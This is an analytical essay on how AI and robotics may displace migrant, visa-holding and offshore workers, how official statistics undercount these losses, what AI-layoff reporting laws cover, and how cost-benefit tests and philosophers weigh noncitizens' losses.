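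Occupational data give a rough idea of current exposure. Sales and office jobs employ 19.9% of native-born workers and 13.6% of foreign-born workers. If AI eliminated 5% of these jobs at random, natives would lose about 1% of their jobs (0.05 × 19.9%) and immigrants about 0.7%. Immigrants are 19% of the labour force but would be only 14% of the people displaced. Noncitizens' share of the displaced would probably be even further below their share of the workforce, because naturalized immigrants are more likely than noncitizens to have office jobs.

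Holders of H-1B visas are the main exception. Roughly two-thirds of approved H-1B petitions are for computer-related jobs. The US immigration service estimated that there were about 583,000 H-1B holders in 2019, so some 390,000 of them would have had such jobs. About 37 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of occupations, so H-1B programmers and analysts would make up around 1% of highly exposed workers, while all H-1B holders make up about 0.3% of the labour force. If AI displaced highly exposed workers at random, H-1B holders would lose about three times as many jobs as their share of the labour force would suggest, but about 99% of the displaced workers would be other people.

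High exposure has not yet led to visibly high losses for this group. The typical H-1B holder is in their early thirties, and experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept pace with those in other occupations. Lichtenberg notes, however, that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers overall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that exposed graduates in California face more layoffs. If AI agents move from junior to senior programming work, H-1B holders will be vulnerable because so many of them do the same kind of job.

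Undocumented workers and guest workers on farm and seasonal visas are at the other extreme, because so much of their work is physical.

### Exposure and the ability to recover

Two people whose jobs are equally exposed to AI can lose very different amounts if they are displaced. In *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) found that 20% of highly exposed workers, more than 6 million people, live in lower-income households. They are more likely than other highly exposed workers to work in office and administrative support. They also tend to be older, better educated and better paid than lower-income workers in general, so AI threatens some of these households' more secure jobs.

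Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, go further and estimate how well the workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Their index of "adaptive capacity" combines four things:

- how much people in the occupation have in savings they can easily use;
- what share of them are 55 or older;
- how many similar jobs there are where they live;
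- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are growing.

Research on earlier job losses supports these choices. After the Great Recession, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have a greater capacity to adapt to job loss, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women and that many are office clerks, secretaries or receptionists.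 The size of this group depends heavily on which occupations the index covers. Another version of the paper, which covers 300 occupations, puts it at 3.3 million.

Most American secretaries and clerks, the largest group of people both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to recover, are citizens and can vote. This is a problem for the whole thesis because it suggests that AI could do its worst damage to people with political voice. Still, having a vote may not get them much help, as American factory workers found when they lost their jobs to imports.

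The index leaves out immigration status, so it probably gives too favourable a picture of skilled visa holders. The citizen and the visa holder who test software for the insurer would receive the same high score, because both have savings, live in a big city and have skills that are useful elsewhere. Savings let the citizen keep looking for a suitable job, but the visa holder will probably run out of time to find one before her money is gone. She also cannot easily use her skills to become a sales manager or open a business, since her next job must qualify for a visa too.

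Undocumented workers have even less time to find a new job, because they cannot claim unemployment insurance. That may explain a preliminary result in *The Role of Immigration in Automation-Induced Displacement and Re-employment*, an abstract of ongoing research that uses American survey data from 2014 to 2025. Immigrants were more likely than natives to be laid off but found new work faster, especially if they came from highly automated industries. Finding work faster is a good sign if the new jobs pay as well as the old ones, but they may not if people had to take the first offer, and the abstract has no figures on pay. Immigrants who left the country after a layoff would also drop out of the survey, which could make immigrants look more successful at finding work than they were.

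Manning and colleagues warn that their index works best when job losses are isolated. A displaced bookkeeper with transferable skills can become a payroll clerk, but not if AI is eliminating payroll clerk jobs at the same time.

### How long physical work stays out of reach

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but it was real factory work of a kind that had long been hard to automate. At that success rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on 40, and someone would have to fix those. One person could perhaps do that for several robots, so most of the jobs could disappear well before the success rate reached 100%.

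Humanoid robots may well displace factory workers before they displace most undocumented workers. A factory has level floors, good lighting and a limited range of parts. It also runs all year, which spreads a robot's cost over many hours of work. American car makers, which already use many robots, employ relatively few immigrants.

Farm work varies more in how easily it can be automated. Dairy farmers can already buy robots that milk cows, and vegetable growers can buy machines that recognize and kill weeds, so machines can now do some of the jobs that migrants do. Picking soft fruit is harder to automate because leaves hide the berries, ripe berries bruise easily, and the picker has to judge which ones to leave for another day. Strawberries in any one field also ripen over a limited season, so a specialized picking robot may stand idle for much of the year. A general-purpose robot that could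 pick in summer and pack in winter would largely avoid this idle time.

Hotel rooms and building sites pose a different difficulty, because each has its own layout and people move around in it. None of these obstacles seems permanent. Recent progress has been so fast that it is unwise to assume they will protect manual workers for decades. The rising cost of legal farm workers also gives American growers a reason to buy robots as soon as working ones are available.

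Robots will probably replace migrants in rich countries before they replace people who do the same jobs in poor ones. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to assess whether current technology could feasibly take over each of 18,797 tasks in 124 countries, given local conditions. Machines that do physical work account for about 5% of the automatable tasks in low-income countries but about 25% in high-income ones. A Mexican migrant who picks berries in California is therefore likely to face competition from robots before a picker in Mexico does. If she loses her job and goes home, she may find the same work there at a much lower wage.

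AI could also hurt manual workers without doing any of their tasks. If it eliminated enough office jobs, displaced clerks might compete with migrants for work in kitchens, warehouses and care homes, much as Norwegians who lost factory jobs to robots could compete for building work. There is little sign of this so far. Employment in exposed occupations is still growing overall, and American-born workers did not take the jobs that immigrants left during the arrests of 2025.

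### Call centres and software firms abroad

Workers who serve foreign clients from their own countries do mostly desk work, because they can only provide what can be sent over the internet or said over the phone. This makes them more exposed to language models than almost any group of migrants. The Philippine industry association counted about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced services at the end of 2024, and the Indian trade body Nasscom put technology industry employment at about 5.8 million in early 2025. Both figures are much larger than the number of H-1B holders.

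Indian technology companies have been hiring far fewer people, but most of the slowdown came too early for AI to explain it. According to Nasscom, the industry added about 450,000 jobs in the year to March 2022 and only about 60,000 in the year to March 2024. Clients had ordered a lot of software during the pandemic, then cut their budgets as interest rates rose. Net hiring rose to about 126,000 the following year.

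In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive denied that AI was the reason and said the company could not find suitable work for people with the affected employees' skills. An outsourcing company has good reason to deny AI's role, because clients would demand lower prices if it admitted that AI could do the work. American companies that want to impress investors have an incentive to attribute job cuts to AI, so neither kind of statement is good evidence of AI's actual effect on jobs.

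Two cases connect AI more directly with contractors' work. In January 2024 the language-learning company Duolingo cut about 10% of its contractors, and a spokesperson said AI was part of the reason. A month later Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents.

Most of Klarna's agents worked for outsourcing companies. Klarna could send those companies less work without laying anyone off, and the companies could move the agents to other clients. The figure of 700 therefore estimates the work replaced, not the number of people who lost their jobs. In 2025 Klarna started recruiting human agents again because it was dissatisfied with the quality of the automated service, which suggests that it had replaced people too quickly.

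AI had begun to change call-centre jobs in India even before ChatGPT. For *AI and Job Quality*, researchers from the non-profit Partnership on AI spoke to agents whose software listened to calls, diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested answers. It also logged the details of each call, which spared the agents a lot of typing. Many of them welcomed the help, although the work had become less challenging. The researchers recorded no job losses. But when software diagnoses the problem and proposes the solution, the agent has little left to do except talk to the customer, which current AI systems can also do.

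### Data labelling

The same research covered data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa, who prepare the examples AI systems learn from. They had been outlining objects in videos by hand, sometimes adjusting the outlines over hundreds of frames. Their employer then introduced software that predicted the remaining outlines from the first. The employer also asked them to test the software and report its mistakes, so they helped improve a tool that reduced the labour needed for each video. Most preferred working with the software because it was faster and less tedious.

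Nobody has a reliable count of data labellers, many of whom work through online platforms for several clients. It is also unclear whether AI has reduced their numbers. As models have learned to do simple labelling themselves, AI developers have wanted fewer people to outline cars in images and more doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge difficult answers. That could move work from labellers in Nairobi to graduates in richer countries, even if total spending on data keeps rising.

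Some well-known job losses in this industry had nothing to do with automation. In January 2023 Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, announced that it would stop moderating content for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and would lay off about 260 people. Another contractor took over the work, so it would be a mistake to count the moderators who lost their jobs as displaced by AI.

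More than 180 of the moderators sued, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that their case against Meta could go ahead in Kenya. Contractors abroad may therefore have slightly more power to sue a client than it first appears. But even if they win, they can hope at most for compensation for how they were dismissed, and a court in Nairobi is unlikely to stop a Californian company from replacing labellers with software.

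### Why local conditions give little protection

Many jobs in poor countries are hard to automate because records are on paper, the internet is unreliable or firms lack suitable equipment. Garg and colleagues judged that 43.2% of tasks in low-income countries could be automated under American conditions but not under local ones. In high-income countries, the figure was 6.7%.

These obstacles protect a clerk in a Kenyan government office but give almost no protection to a labeller whose client is in San Francisco. The client chooses the technology, already has the data in digital form and can switch to AI without changing anything in Kenya. The American score is therefore the better guide to the labeller's exposure. According to Garg and colleagues, clerical jobs are exposed even under conditions in poor countries, where automation is more likely to replace workers than to assist them.

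Displaced workers in many of these countries would end up in informal jobs, such as street trading or casual labour, which offer no social insurance. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) model the effect of cheaper AI on a typical Latin American economy, where about half of all workers are informal. In their model, cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers if it replaces them, and displaced workers move into informal jobs. It creates formal jobs if it makes formal workers more productive instead.

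Offshore workers may fare worse than this model implies. The model assumes that local firms buy the AI, so the economy gains something from cheaper technology even when workers lose. When an American client replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the client keeps the savings, and the Philippines loses the jobs and the export income.

Filipino and Kenyan workers can vote for politicians who promise retraining or unemployment benefits, but their governments cannot tax a foreign company's savings from AI or make it renew a contract. American legislators have more influence over such companies, but they answer to American workers. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI or with someone abroad, and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Call-centre workers in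 Ohio can ask their senators to support the bill, but those in Manila have no representatives in Congress.

### Which groups fit the premise

| Group | How much of the work AI can do in late 2026 | Evidence of losses from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre workers and data labellers abroad | Much of it | A few documented cases; no reliable total |
| Indian technology staff | Much of the routine programming and support | Slower hiring, at first mostly for other reasons |
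| Foreign graduates seeking a first job in the United States | Much of the entry-level work | Fewer openings for young workers generally; no figures by visa |
| Experienced H-1B holders in software | A growing share | No general decline yet |
| Farm, building and cleaning workers without secure residence | Little; robots are improving | Almost none |

Premise 4 is true now for contractors abroad and for skilled visa holders, particularly those looking for a first job. It may become true for farm and building workers as robots improve, and some packing and weeding jobs could be lost early. It is not yet true for most undocumented workers in the United States, who have the most to fear from losing a job.

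The other premises apply to these groups to different degrees. Companies can drop contractors abroad at little expense, and those contractors bear the loss in countries with few benefits. Both facts fit the argument well. However, their low pay can delay their replacement, and there is little evidence that AI has already eliminated many of their jobs. H-1B holders are expensive enough to be worth replacing and may have to leave the country when they lose their jobs, but they are too few to account for more than a small share of American losses. For now, the largest documented effect in the United States is the shortage of entry-level jobs, which mainly affects young citizens.

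## How displacement is counted and who is missed

Economists have so far documented AI displacement mainly among young citizens, but official statistics also cover citizens better than anyone else. They don't include contractors in Manila, for example, or visa holders once they fly home after a layoff.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, all with jobs, and AI then takes over the work of 100 migrants. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work in the town. If *N* workers live there at first, *D* of them lose their jobs and *E* of those leave, the rate is

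(D − E) / (N − E).

| | All 100 stay | 80 leave | All 100 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the town | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Unemployed people | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Labour force | 1,000 | 920 | 900 |
| Unemployment rate | 10% | 2.2% | 0% |

The town loses 100 jobs each time, but unemployment rises only if some of the migrants stay. Since robots and recessions have both led migrants to leave affected areas, a low unemployment rate is weak evidence that AI has not harmed migrants.

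The number of jobs shows the full loss but not its cause. If immigration arrests had frightened the 100 migrants away and nobody had replaced them, the town would also have 900 jobs and no unemployment. Vacancies would help distinguish the two cases, because an employer who lost workers to arrests still wants to fill their posts, while one who automated the work does not.

### What the main sources leave out

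| Source | Who is included | Who is missing | Likely error for workers without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household surveys | Residents who agree to answer | People who have left, people afraid to answer, contractors abroad | Unemployment too low; job totals wrong in either direction |
| Payroll records | Employees on the books | Cash workers, the self-employed, contractors | Losses too low, and hard to divide by status |
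| Unemployment claims | Eligible people who apply | Most temporary migrants, all undocumented workers | Losses too low |
| Mass-layoff notices | Employees in large layoffs | Small layoffs, many seasonal workers, unfilled posts | Losses too low |
| Employers' stated reasons | Job cuts that companies announce and explain | Unannounced cuts, cancelled contracts | Wrong in either direction |
| AI-use surveys | People and firms still working | Displaced workers, rejected applicants, suppliers abroad | Losses usually too low |

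The main US payroll survey asks roughly 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ. It excludes farms, but it would record the town's 100 lost jobs whether or not the migrants left. *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought* (Camarota 2026) points out that the survey has almost no information on who holds the jobs. Private payroll records, such as the ADP data on young workers, follow individuals, but when someone disappears from them, researchers cannot tell whether she joined a firm with another payroll provider, stopped working or left the country. Undocumented employees who use borrowed Social Security numbers may also look like citizens.

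Unemployment claims would count a citizen who lost his job testing software for an insurer, but probably not his colleague on an H-1B visa, since H-1B workers can rarely claim. If 100 undocumented migrants in a town lost their jobs, claims would not rise.

Mass-layoff notices have high thresholds. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the federal rules apply only to employers with at least 100 full-time staff. A layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it affects at least a third of the full-time workforce at one site. An employer with 1,000 full-time workers at a site could therefore dismiss 300 of them at once without giving notice.

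The reasons employers give for layoffs depend on the audience. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that companies nationwide attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. New York has asked employers since 2025 to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI played a part, and in the first year none said it did. The national count covers many more employers and smaller cuts, which partly explains the difference, but executives also seem more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labour department.

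Some announced cuts are also only plans. Blumenfeld reports that Procter & Gamble intends to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. A company with that much time can cut many jobs by not replacing people who quit.

Surveys of AI use reach people who still have jobs, so their answers can make AI look harmless even if it has displaced some of their former colleagues. The Danish study of chatbots reduced this problem by using official pay records, which continue after a person changes employer. But a survey of Danish workplaces would not reach a supplier's staff in another country.

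### Missing respondents in the household survey

The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households a month. Interviewers ask where people were born and whether they are citizens, but not what visa they hold. Statisticians weight the responses so that the survey matches the Census Bureau's population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. They don't weight them to match estimates of the number of citizens or immigrants, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026).

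Weighting survey responses to match population estimates causes problems when immigrants stop answering. Suppose the Census Bureau estimates that an area has 3,000 Hispanic men in their thirties. The survey reaches 60 who were born in the United States and 40 noncitizens, so each man represents 30 people. The next month, 10 of the noncitizens do not answer. The remaining 90 men must still represent 3,000 people, so each man's weight rises to 33.3.

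| | US-born men | Noncitizen men |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in the first month | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Estimate in the second month | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| True number if the missing men left the country | 1,800 | 900 |
| True number if they stayed and refused to answer | 1,800 | 1,200 |

The survey adds 200 US-born men who do not exist, whether the missing noncitizens left or stayed. Because most men in their thirties work, most of these extra men are counted as employed, and citizens appear to be moving into migrants' jobs. The survey also reports a fall in the number of noncitizens, which is too small if the missing men left and did not happen if they stayed.

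Between January and November 2025, the survey's estimate of noncitizens aged 16 or over fell by 2.2 million, while its estimate of the US-born rose by 3.8 million. The Congressional Budget Office had projected that the US-born group would grow by about 1 million. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) found that the number of noncitizens who answered the survey fell by 16.6%, compared with about 6% for both naturalized immigrants and the US-born. Most of the difference came from households new to the survey. People leaving the country should have reduced responses from new and returning households alike, so the pattern suggests that many noncitizens were still in the country but wary of an unfamiliar government interviewer.

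The St. Louis Fed also worked backwards from payroll figures to estimate how many immigrants had left. Employers had added the equivalent of 512,000 jobs. If the US-born population grew by 1 million and 59% of the newcomers worked, they would have filled 590,000 jobs, which means immigrants must have lost 78,000. Since 63.5% of immigrants work, the net number who left was about

78,000 / 0.635 ≈ 123,000.

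A lower estimate of job growth from the Federal Reserve's staff raises this to 627,000, still far below the drop of 1.86 million that the survey recorded in the whole immigrant population. But the calculation assumes that employment rates stayed the same, so it counts every job that immigrants lost as a departure from the country and cannot detect immigrants who stayed and lost work to a machine.

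Other researchers think more of the decline was real. *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey* (Camarota and Zeigler, 2025), written for a think tank that favours lower immigration, calls it very likely real. *The U.S.-Born Unemployment Rate Increased in the Past 12 Months* (National Foundation for American Policy, 2026) argues from the survey's overall response rate, which was slightly higher in August and September 2025 than in January, even though the survey found over a million fewer foreign-born workers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noncitizens were only about 7% of respondents. If a tenth of them stopped answering, the total number of respondents would fall by 0.7%, which a small increase in responses from everyone else could easily hide.

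Brookings (2026) estimated that net migration in 2025 was between −295,000 and −10,000, and warned that the government had been releasing less of the data needed for such estimates. That range fits better with the St. Louis Fed's figures than with the survey's.

### The jump of January 2026

The survey's first figures for January 2026 showed 664,000 fewer US-born adults and 830,000 more foreign-born adults than in December. They also showed 1.2 million fewer US-born workers and 600,000 more immigrant workers. The National Foundation for American Policy called these employment changes implausible. Taken literally, they would have suggested that immigrants were rapidly replacing American workers, the opposite of what the 2025 figures had seemed to show.

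Jumps in January usually come from the yearly update of the population estimates behind the weights. According to Washington Monthly (2025), the January 2025 update added 1.2 million US-born workers on paper, more than half of the increase in US-born employment over the year to July. An update cannot explain the jump in January 2026, because a government shutdown in the autumn had delayed that year's update and the first January figures still used the old population estimates.

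The shutdown disrupted recruitment for the survey in October, and only 64.3% of households responded in January, so chance differences in the sample probably explain much of the 830,000 jump. The old population estimates are a less likely cause. Camarota (2026), in *What to Make of Foreign-Born Numbers in the January 2026 Employment Data?*, notes that they assumed net migration of 2.79 million a year, compared with 1.3 million in the new ones. He reasoned that this inflated the number of Hispanic and Asian residents, who are more likely to be immigrants. But the new estimates turned out to include more people aged 16 or over in both groups, about 1.3 million more Asian and 400,000 more Hispanic residents, partly because they drew on updated data from the 2020 census. The old migration rate had also applied throughout 2025, and one more month of it would add only a fraction of the 830,000.

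In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its January figures to match new population estimates. Applying the new estimates to December 2025 would have lowered the number of people counted as employed by 1.4 million without anyone losing a job. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminates a net 11,000 jobs a month, a pace at which it would take almost 11 years to eliminate 1.4 million. The Bureau does not revise earlier years, so the December and January figures are based on different population estimates. After the revision, Camarota found 1.1 million fewer foreign-born adults in February 2026 than in January 2025.

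These changes affect rates less than totals, and the new weights left the national unemployment rate unchanged. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who leave, as the town of 1,000 workers shows. Researchers who want to study noncitizens' losses from AI therefore have to use totals distorted by the weights, use rates distorted by departures, or find a source that follows individuals.

### Guessing who is undocumented

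Researchers usually estimate the undocumented population by subtracting the number of legal immigrants in government records from the foreign-born population in a survey. Suppose a country has 50 million foreign-born residents, of whom 37 million are there legally and 13 million are undocumented. If the survey finds only 49 million, it is 2% too low, but the estimate of undocumented people drops to 12 million, which is almost 8% too low. Late records add to the uncertainty. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Overall Foreign-Born Population Down 2.2 Million January to July* called its estimate of the undocumented population for July 2025 preliminary because some of the necessary records were not yet available.

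Researchers who study jobs usually have to infer which people are undocumented, so Cox and East, for example, report results for immigrants who are "likely undocumented". Some people in that group will be citizens or legal residents, which makes harm to the undocumented look smaller than it is. If 60% of the group's workers are undocumented, and a machine eliminates 10% of undocumented workers' jobs and nobody else's, the group's employment falls by only 6%.

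Departures can also raise a group's employment rate when nobody has found a job. Suppose a group consists of 60 undocumented people, 42 of whom have jobs, and 40 legal residents, 32 of whom have jobs. The employment rate is 74%. If half the undocumented people leave, including half of those with jobs, 53 of the remaining 70 people work, and the rate rises to 76%.

Some methods guess a person's immigration status from their job or benefits, which is risky in a study of job loss because losing a job can change both. If researchers count anyone who receives certain public benefits as a legal resident, a displaced worker previously counted as unauthorized may be counted as legal once their household starts to receive those benefits. Likewise, if researchers identify H-1B holders by their computer jobs, a programmer who takes work in a shop will no longer be counted as an H-1B holder.

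### The end of the farm surveys

The US government has stopped collecting much of its data on the workers whom picking robots would displace. Its Farm Labor Survey asked roughly 18,000 farm operators about the number, hours and wages of the workers they hired. The Department of Agriculture ended the survey in August 2025, as the Economic Policy Institute's *USDA ends the Agricultural (Farm) Labor Survey* reported. The Data Rescue Project's archive of government data, *National Agricultural Statistics Service Farm Labor Surveys*, still listed it as discontinued in July 2026.

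The Department of Labor cancelled a separate survey that interviewed farm workers themselves. The survey had run for 30 years, according to Radio Bilingüe's *U.S. Department of Labor suspends farm labor survey* (2025), and was one of very few that asked directly about legal status.

The employers' survey mattered for pay as well as research, because the government had long used it to set minimum wages for guest workers. DTN's *USDA Wants to End Farm Labor Survey* (2025) reports that farm employers' groups praised the decision to end it, and that a court had struck down a wage rule for H-2A workers days earlier. Without the survey, it will be harder to tell whether growers who buy robots hire fewer people, cut their hours or leave fields unplanted.

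### Laws that make firms report AI layoffs

California passed the most detailed reporting law, SB 951, in September 2026. When AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer's notice must state the number, occupations and locations of the affected jobs, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of technology. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) sets no starting date, and most California laws without one take effect on 1 January, though Giella gives the date as July 2027.

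The law covers sites with at least 75 workers that lay off 50 or more within 30 days. It counts only employees who have worked there for six of the past 12 months and excludes people hired for seasonal jobs. This leaves out guest workers who come for the harvest, though H-1B programmers count on the same terms as other employees. The notice doesn't include citizenship or visa status, so the quarterly summaries will not show how many displaced workers were migrants.

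Earlier drafts of the bill would have covered more people. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that one version included independent contractors who had worked for a firm for at least six months. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that legislators also dropped a duty to report when a firm stops hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law only calls for a report on such hiring freezes from the state's employment department by 2028. The best evidence of AI displacement so far concerns jobs that young people never got, so the law will miss the main effect. The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, so union members with jobs helped to win the notices. Contractors and future applicants are much harder to organize, which may be part of why the bill stopped covering them.

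New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require all publicly traded firms, and any other firm with more than 50 employees, to estimate each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many had their hours changed because of it, and how many positions it had left unfilled, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. In late August 2026, supporters were still urging the governor to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI is involved.

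The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some large private firms to report quarterly counts of layoffs, new hires, retraining and positions they chose not to fill because of AI. The House introduced its own version in June 2026, and neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. The bill would improve on California's law by including unfilled positions, but it limits every count to the United States and does not mention contractors or suppliers. If the insurer used the same software to replace two testers in Ohio and 200 contract testers in Bangalore, it would report only the two layoffs in Ohio.

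Neither California's law nor the federal bill would solve the problem of attribution, because employers would still decide for themselves whether AI was a "substantial" cause. The absence of AI from New York's notices suggests that many will decide it was not. Asking firms which tasks they have automated, and then comparing their hiring with that of similar firms, would be more reliable than asking them whether AI was a cause.

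### A better count

A fuller measure would add up all the work a firm stops paying for, whether employees or contractors did it. Suppose the insurer dismisses its two testers, does not replace three others who quit, and cuts the hours it buys from a testing company in India from 20,000 a year to 8,000. If a full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year, the 12,000 hours cut from the contract equal six jobs.

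| Work the insurer no longer buys | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|
| Layoffs | 2 |
| Posts left unfilled | 3 |
| Contractor hours | 6 |
| Total | 11 |

A layoff count would record two of the 11 jobs and suggest that half the displaced workers were citizens, when at least six of the jobs belonged to workers in India. The insurer might have cut back for other reasons, such as losing customers or moving the contract elsewhere, so researchers would need to compare it with insurers that had not adopted the software and subtract any jobs the software created. Companies already have most of the figures needed, because contractors bill them for the work. If a contract has a fixed price instead of an hourly rate, spending could be a rough substitute for hours, though it may fall because prices dropped.

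These totals would show how much work disappeared but not what happened to the workers. Tracing migrants who go home would require linked pay records from both countries. Mexico and India have large databases of formal employees, but a returning worker who sells food on the street will not appear in them. Treating her as having no income would exaggerate her loss, while leaving her out would probably understate the average loss, because people in informal jobs tend to earn less. A telephone survey of returned workers could fill some of the gap if researchers asked for contact details and consent before the workers left.

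### Data that could help find people

A file that linked legal status, workplace and address would also help immigration officers. The household survey is confidential and used only for statistics, yet many noncitizens seem to be avoiding it. Their fear has some basis, since in April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities. Anonymous figures can also be dangerous. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army plan their removal to camps.

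Being counted is much riskier for some groups than for others. Nobody can learn a worker's immigration status from data on contractor hours. The government already knows who holds an H-1B visa and which firm sponsors them, so a confidential study of their earnings after a layoff would add little danger. Undocumented workers have far more to lose, and a promise of confidentiality from one administration may not bind the next.

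Researchers can sometimes ask about status without learning any individual's answer. In a method called randomized response, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If a share *p* of the group is undocumented, the expected share of "yes" answers is

y = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p = 2y − 1.

If 62% say "yes", about 24% are undocumented. The coin adds noise, so the survey needs roughly five times as many respondents as a direct question would for the same precision. The protection is also incomplete. A person who says "yes" has a 39% chance of being undocumented (0.24 / 0.62), compared with 24% for the group as a whole, so someone afraid of deportation may reasonably refuse to take part.

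For undocumented workers, it seems better to give up some precision than to build a file that links individual workers' records. Researchers could compare jobs and hours by occupation, employer size and region, and use anonymous surveys to estimate roughly what share of each workforce is undocumented. Their results would have wider margins of error, and they would learn little about what happens to workers after they leave a job. Firms can report unfilled posts and contractor hours without naming any worker, so those can be counted without losing precision.

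## Policies for sharing the losses, and whose losses count

Even with a full count of the jobs the insurer cut, a government deciding how to respond would have to judge how much a loss matters when the person who bears it cannot vote or lives abroad. Anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis makes this judgment, often without saying so, when choosing whose gains and losses to include.

### Weights in a cost-benefit test

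Suppose that automating a region's packing plants brings citizens $100 million in profits and lower prices, and costs migrant packers $120 million in pay. If a dollar that a migrant loses counts *a* times as much as a dollar that a citizen gains, the net benefit in millions is

100 − 120a.

The project passes if only citizens count (a = 0) and fails if everyone counts equally (a = 1). It breaks even at a = 100/120, or about 0.83.

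Another reason to weight dollars differently is that they matter more to poorer people. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. If the citizens who gain have incomes of $60,000 a year and the packers have incomes of $30,000, each dollar the packers lose should then count double.

| Weight on migrants as noncitizens | Net benefit, ignoring income | Net benefit if packers' dollars count double |
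|---|---|---|
| None | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Half | +$40 million | −$20 million |
| Full | −$20 million | −$140 million |

So someone who favours citizens over migrants by two to one should still reject the project if they also care about poverty in this way.

White House guidance from 2003 tells American agencies to focus on how a regulation affects "citizens and residents". The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that allowed income weights, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance in 2025. Under that guidance, a migrant's loss counts in full while she lives in the United States but hardly at all after she goes home. An official who expected the packers to leave could therefore approve a measure that would fail the test if they stayed.

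A change can pass the test without anyone compensating the losers, as happened with the tomato pickers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. In the model, a tax on the workers who gain can keep the losers' pay at its old level and still leave those taxed better off. But the government would need to get the money to the losers, which is hard if they have left the country.

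### What states owe migrants

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a country may choose whom to admit, but may not keep people who live and work under its laws as a permanent class without political rights. He compares Europe's guest workers to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who could almost never become citizens. Walzer thinks citizens who don't want such workers as fellow members must get the work done without them.

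The best reply is that some migrants do not want membership. A picker who comes for two summers to pay for a house in Mexico may care much more about her wages than about an American vote, and a rule that every admission must lead to citizenship might keep her out. This reply is persuasive for short seasonal work, but much less so for Indian programmers who have renewed their H-1B visas for ten years while waiting for permanent residence.

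Joseph Carens argues in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013) that migrants' claims grow stronger the longer they stay. People form friendships, raise children and settle into a place whatever their legal status, and he thinks that after five to seven years even undocumented residents have a strong claim to remain. Temporary workers have weaker claims, but he argues that they should have access to benefits tied to employment, such as unemployment insurance. On that view, it is unfair that H-1B workers can rarely claim unemployment benefits when their American employers pay unemployment tax on their wages.

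If migrants' claims grow stronger the longer they stay, as Carens argues, governments have a reason to send them home early. Swiss seasonal permits lasted at most nine months a year, and workers needed several full seasons to qualify for a better permit. Carens's view also gives the least protection to new arrivals, who may still owe money to the recruiters who found them their jobs.

Neither philosopher's argument covers a call-centre agent in Manila, who has never lived in the client's country, but Robert Goodin's does. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), he argues that a democratic decision should include everyone whose interests it might affect. He accepts that this would give almost everybody a say in almost everything, and considers weaker substitutes, such as compensating outsiders.

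Robert Nozick had already offered a counterexample in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The example is a strong argument against giving the agent in Manila a vote on what an American company buys, but a weaker one against giving her notice or severance pay, since she may have organized her life around that company's work for years.

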